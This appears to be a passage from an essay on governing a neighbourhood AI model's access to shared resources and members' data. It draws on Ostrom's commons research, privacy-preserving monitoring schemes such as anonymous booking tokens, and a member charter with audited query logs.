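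Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to an elected official, the syndic, who must farm land on the same canal and can lose his job if he shares out the water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint can take it to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Nobody brings a lawyer, and the syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision. The court records its decision but not what people said.

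Two books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most, and the amount varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably what they could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared in the book again. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if guards missed three out of four thefts, the rate was only about 3 per cent.

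Fines of a few pennies can't have frightened many people. Ostrom argues that most people will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it, because nobody wants to be the only one who does. When a guard catches a thief, the other farmers learn that they aren't fools for waiting their turn. If she is right, the forty households mainly need to know that cheating is rare, and the assistant could often tell them that by reporting a percentage, without naming anyone.

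### Later tests

Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and 77 individual cases. The table shows how often three of the features appeared in successes and failures, excluding cases with too little information.

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
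| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

The principle that monitors should be accountable had the strongest support of any principle. In Nepal, for example, households in one community paid and supervised their own forest guards, while local authorities paid the guards in another. By the end of the study, overcutting was becoming a problem in the second community's forest.

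These are correlations, and poor conditions can lead a community to adopt monitoring. Cox and colleagues cite an Indian study that found guards in the forests that were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire them when a forest is in trouble. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases using a version of the list with eleven principles. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 principles, compared with 4.3 for failures. The researchers concluded that success depends on combinations of principles, so a community that adopts only monitoring shouldn't expect much.

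Randomised trials provide firmer evidence about monitoring itself. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports trials that introduced monitoring to 400 communities in six countries and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced the use of forests and water and made users somewhat more satisfied. Purohit's summary of the trials, under the same title, adds that monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

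Better behaviour doesn't guarantee a healthier resource, either. *Cooperation in the Commons* reports on a four-year programme in Namibia that improved eight of thirteen measures of social outcomes and behaviour. The programme had no effect or a negative effect on the pasture, the cattle and household finances, perhaps because communities couldn't keep out other people's herds. The forty households don't have that problem, because outsiders can't draw power from their battery.

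### When software keeps watch

A ditch-rider costs money and can watch only one gate at a time. An assistant connected to the battery's meter and the car locks could check every use for almost no extra money, but it would also record people who had done nothing wrong. Castellón's books list offences, and Ostrom had to estimate the number of lawful turns because nobody had written them down. An assistant would have logged every turn, which would also have shown when each farmer was out in his fields.

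An assistant would also remember for longer than a guard, who will probably forget a single late return. The assistant could bring it up four years later, when the member stands for the committee.

A guard's discretion is harder to replace. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, guards known as "detectives" patrolled on horseback and could settle a small offence on the spot by demanding some sake. One detective in the village of Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village still fined them, but accepted a donation to the school. An assistant could have immediately issued all thirty the standard penalty without anyone discussing the date.

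Software could imitate this leniency only by collecting more information about people. To adjust a fine to what somebody can afford, it would need information about their income, and to excuse a car returned late, it would need information about the driver's sick child. It would be better for the assistant to report only that a booking ran over, and for a person to ask why. That person could follow the Valencian court's example and record the outcome without the reasons.

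### Checks that name nobody until a limit is passed

The mildest check is an alert about total use. If the battery's meter shows that last night's charging used 12 kWh more than the bookings allowed, the assistant can tell everybody that someone seems to have charged without a slot. A member who forgot to book can then own up or just stop. If the unbooked charging continues for three weeks, the community can vote for a closer check. Some experimental evidence supports asking before compelling. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which players drawing on a shared resource could end up taking less when they shared information voluntarily than when they had to.

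Random spot checks reveal a little more. *VPriv* (Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, 2009) describes a road-toll system that calculates what drivers owe without revealing their routes, and uses unpredictable spot checks to deter cheating. The forty households could do something similar with their battery. Every night, each home's meter would send the assistant a sealed reading, which the household could later open but not alter. At the end of the month, the software would pick three nights at random, and the household would open only those nights' readings.

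Suppose a household took more than its share on ten nights out of thirty. The chance that all three checks miss those nights is (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28), or 28 per cent, so the chance of discovery is 72 per cent. If the household took too much on only one night, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. The assistant sees a tenth of the readings, and a single lapse usually goes undetected, which is probably what most neighbours would want.

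A community could use anonymous tokens to limit how often someone may do something. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a user can prove that she is entitled to something, up to a fixed number of times in each period. Nobody can tell who she is or link any two uses to the same person. To exceed the limit, she has to reuse a token, which can reveal her identity.

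### A month of car bookings

Suppose each household may book the shared cars four times a month. An organiser checks the membership list once and issues each household a dispenser, which is a phone app that produces four new tokens every month. The organiser can't recognise the tokens afterwards. In simplified form, a booking works like this.

1. The phone requests a time and sends a token's serial number.
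2. The booking software replies with a random number, called a challenge.
3. The phone sends back an answer calculated from the challenge and the household's identity number, with a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation honestly.
4. The software stores the serial number, the challenge and the answer, and sends a code that opens the car.

The answer hides the identity number on a straight line, much as the Danish auction hid farmers' bids. Suppose the line for household 17's third token starts at 17 and rises by 5 at each step. If the challenge is 2, the phone returns 27. That one point reveals nothing about the identity number.

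For a fifth booking in the same month, the household has to reuse one of its four tokens. If it picks the third, the software recognises the serial number and sends a different challenge, perhaps 6, and the phone has to answer 47. The software now has two points on the line. The line rises by 20 over four steps, or 5 a step, so it must start at 17.

Camenisch and colleagues also describe "glitch protection", which detects a reused token but keeps the user anonymous unless she reuses tokens too often. Another option lets the issuer trace everything a cheat has done or will do with her tokens. A car scheme should use glitch protection but leave out tracing, or a few rushed trips to hospital could reveal a year of a family's movements. If Mr Ali needs more than four bookings, the organiser who handles medical priority can issue his family a second dispenser, and the booking software couldn't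 distinguish its tokens from anybody else's.

The scheme's most obvious weakness is that anyone in the street can see who gets into the car. Tokens only prevent the organisers and the operator from having a searchable list of trips. They also don't help identify the driver when somebody scrapes a door or gets a speeding ticket. *SePCAR* (Symeonidis, Aly and colleagues, 2017) includes procedures for disputes and police requests in its private car-sharing system. For forty neighbours, it might be enough for each driver to leave their name in a sealed envelope in the glovebox, and for the next driver to shred it unopened if the car is undamaged. But speeding tickets can take weeks to arrive, so somebody would have to keep the envelopes for longer and could open them.

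Anonymous users can also tie up a service with bookings they don't need. Huang calls this a "double-reservation attack" in a thesis on automated parking. Four tokens limit the damage, though a family can still book four Saturdays and never turn up.

A hidden counter could deal with no-shows and late returns. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) proposes one that would let a website raise or lower a visitor's allowance without learning its value or who she is. In the car scheme, a member's phone would hand over its counter with each booking and get it back when she returned the car, reduced if the next driver had been kept waiting. That driver would monitor late returns, like the farmer at the next gate. Mozilla has only sketched the design and says it still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

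### Who may question the assistant

Valencia's farmers watch the ditch-riders as well as one another. But an organiser with access to the assistant can look into everybody's affairs without any member noticing. A charter, a written set of rules for the assistant and the people who run it, can let members watch the organiser too.

The rules need to be specific. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* (Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe) describes a grammar for rules about information that specifies who and what a rule covers, its aim, its conditions, what people may or must do, and the consequence of breaking it. A clause for the rent fund might read: "The two members of the payments panel may read an application only to decide on it, and only until they have paid or refused it. Anyone who reads one for another reason leaves the panel for two years." The software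 should enforce this by giving nobody else access to the applications. Otherwise, what people do can diverge from the written rule, as it did when Sacramento's utility printed "ongoing investigation" on its own request form.

Members can use a query log to check whether organisers follow the rules. The log should record who asked, when, for what stated purpose and what the assistant answered, since an innocent question can produce a revealing answer. But if everybody could read that "the treasurer looked up household 9's arrears", they would learn from the log that household 9 was in debt. Each member should therefore see every query about her own household in full, but only the number and type of queries about other households. Organisers must not be able to edit the log, so an outsider should hold a copy.

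In Murcia, another of Ostrom's Spanish cases, the water court draws its members by lot every month from the representatives of the canals. The forty households could choose auditors by lot too, drawing two members every quarter and adding somebody from another community. The auditors would compare a sample of queries with the stated purposes and ask the assistant a few forbidden questions to see whether it answers.

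New uses of the data, such as connecting the assistant to doorbell cameras, should need a secret ballot of all forty households, and permission should lapse after a year unless members renew it. Some protections should be beyond any vote. For example, thirty-nine households shouldn't be able to make the fortieth disclose a diagnosis or where a frightened woman lives.

A member who stops using the assistant should still be able to get food, lifts and emergency power by asking a person, on the same terms and without a fee like Sacramento's. The committee should delete her messages, her profile and anything the assistant inferred about her within a month of her leaving. It may have to keep payment records for tax and the details of an unsettled accident claim. The auditors can check the deletion by asking the assistant about her, although this won't reveal copies in the operator's backups.

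Only a contract or the law can bind the operator, because the charter applies only to members. Community groups on commercial platforms depend on the owner's interests continuing to match their own, according to an essay in Technology and Society. The contract should therefore require the operator to log its own staff's access, give notice before adding features, and let the community take its records elsewhere.

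### Toronto and Barcelona

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a lakeside district with sensors in its streets and buildings. After a year of questions about privacy, Sidewalk proposed that an independent data trust approve and oversee data collection there. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser that month because the company wouldn't guarantee that other firms would remove people's identities at the point of collection. Critics also objected that Sidewalk, which wanted to use the data, was designing the body that would supervise it.

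Sidewalk agreed to drop the trust in October 2019 and accept oversight under existing law. In May 2020 it abandoned the project, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The trust never governed any data, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But residents had little reason to think of the trust as theirs. The forty households would repeat the mistake if they let the assistant's operator write their charter.

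Barcelona's city council led DECODE, a project the European Union funded from 2017 to 2019. In one pilot, residents could sign a petition through an app that proved they lived in the city without revealing their names. In another, people with noise sensors in their homes chose which data to share and with whom. DECODE got further than Toronto's trust partly because its tools had narrow purposes and participants set the terms. It was also a research project with technical staff and a fixed end date, and its pilots relied on volunteers. The pilots showed that such tools can work, but they did not show whether forty busy households could keep them running for ten years.

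### Three requests

No charter will anticipate every question. When the charter doesn't cover a question, the assistant should usually disclose as little as it can and pass the question to a person, because the committee can later reverse a refusal but can't take back a disclosure. Emergencies are the main exception. If the power fails, for example, the assistant should immediately tell an organiser which home has a breathing machine.

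**An organiser asks who has not contributed to the fund this quarter.** The question is fair, since members may stop paying if they think others have stopped. The Japanese villages kept accounts of who had done their share of the communal work, and excused people for illness or family tragedy. The charter should let organisers see how many households haven't paid, and have the assistant remind each one privately. If a household misses two quarters, only the treasurer should get its name, so that he can ask what is wrong. Households that he has excused should appear as paid. If the charter doesn't cover this, the assistant should give the number, send the reminders and refer the request for names to the whole committee.

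The charter should forbid a landlord on the committee to ask who requested help with the rent, just as a syndic on Valencia's water court can't judge a case from his own canal. It should also forbid him to ask how many of his own tenants applied, because he could probably guess who they were. If only the payments panel can open applications, and he can't sit on it, the assistant doesn't have to recognise his motives or notice that a question such as "Who should get the leaflet about debt advice?" could reveal the applicants. If the charter doesn't cover such requests, the assistant should refuse them, log them and tell the auditors. The fund should also pay tenants rather than landlords, because otherwise he would learn the names from his bank statement.

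**A member asks for everything the assistant holds about her.** The charter should give her all of it within a week, including inferences and the log of queries about her. But other people have supplied some of it. If the violent former husband made the same request, a full answer might include a warning that his former wife gave about him. The assistant should therefore hold back what others said in confidence until a person has reviewed it. It should tell every member who asks that their copy may omit such material, so that the notice doesn't alert him to the warning. If the charter doesn't cover such requests, the assistant should do the same. In either case, it should hand over the file only after an organiser has spoken to the member alone, because a controlling partner could send the request from her phone.

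### Where a charter is weak

A small community can be more oppressive than a distant company. Ostrom describes Japanese villages that could ostracise or banish people for the worst offences, and an irrigation assembly in Alicante where a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote, although 63 per cent of farms were smaller than one hectare. These institutions lasted for centuries, but that doesn't prove they were fair. Secret ballots and protections that no majority can remove would help a member whose neighbours dislike her, but she may still need to appeal to someone outside the community.

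Most members will also miss most meetings. If nine of forty households turn up, five can decide for everyone, and those five are likely to be the organisers and their friends. Permissions should therefore lapse unless members renew them, so that apathy leaves the assistant with fewer powers. Taking ballots door to door would also help, though the same few volunteers would probably have to do it.

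Consent is weak when people can't do without the resource, as when a family can't pay its rent. The charter should therefore limit what anyone may ask of applicants for food, rent and emergency power, even if the applicants would agree to more. Otherwise the organisers keep the unchecked power that republican theorists call domination, and the charter makes it look legitimate.

The law overrides all of this. A court can order the committee to hand over records even if all forty households voted to keep them secret. The law can also protect a member against her neighbours, since people in the European Union can demand a copy of their data whatever a committee has decided. The charter should therefore never promise absolute secrecy, but it can require the committee to tell the people concerned about any demand for records, unless the law forbids it.
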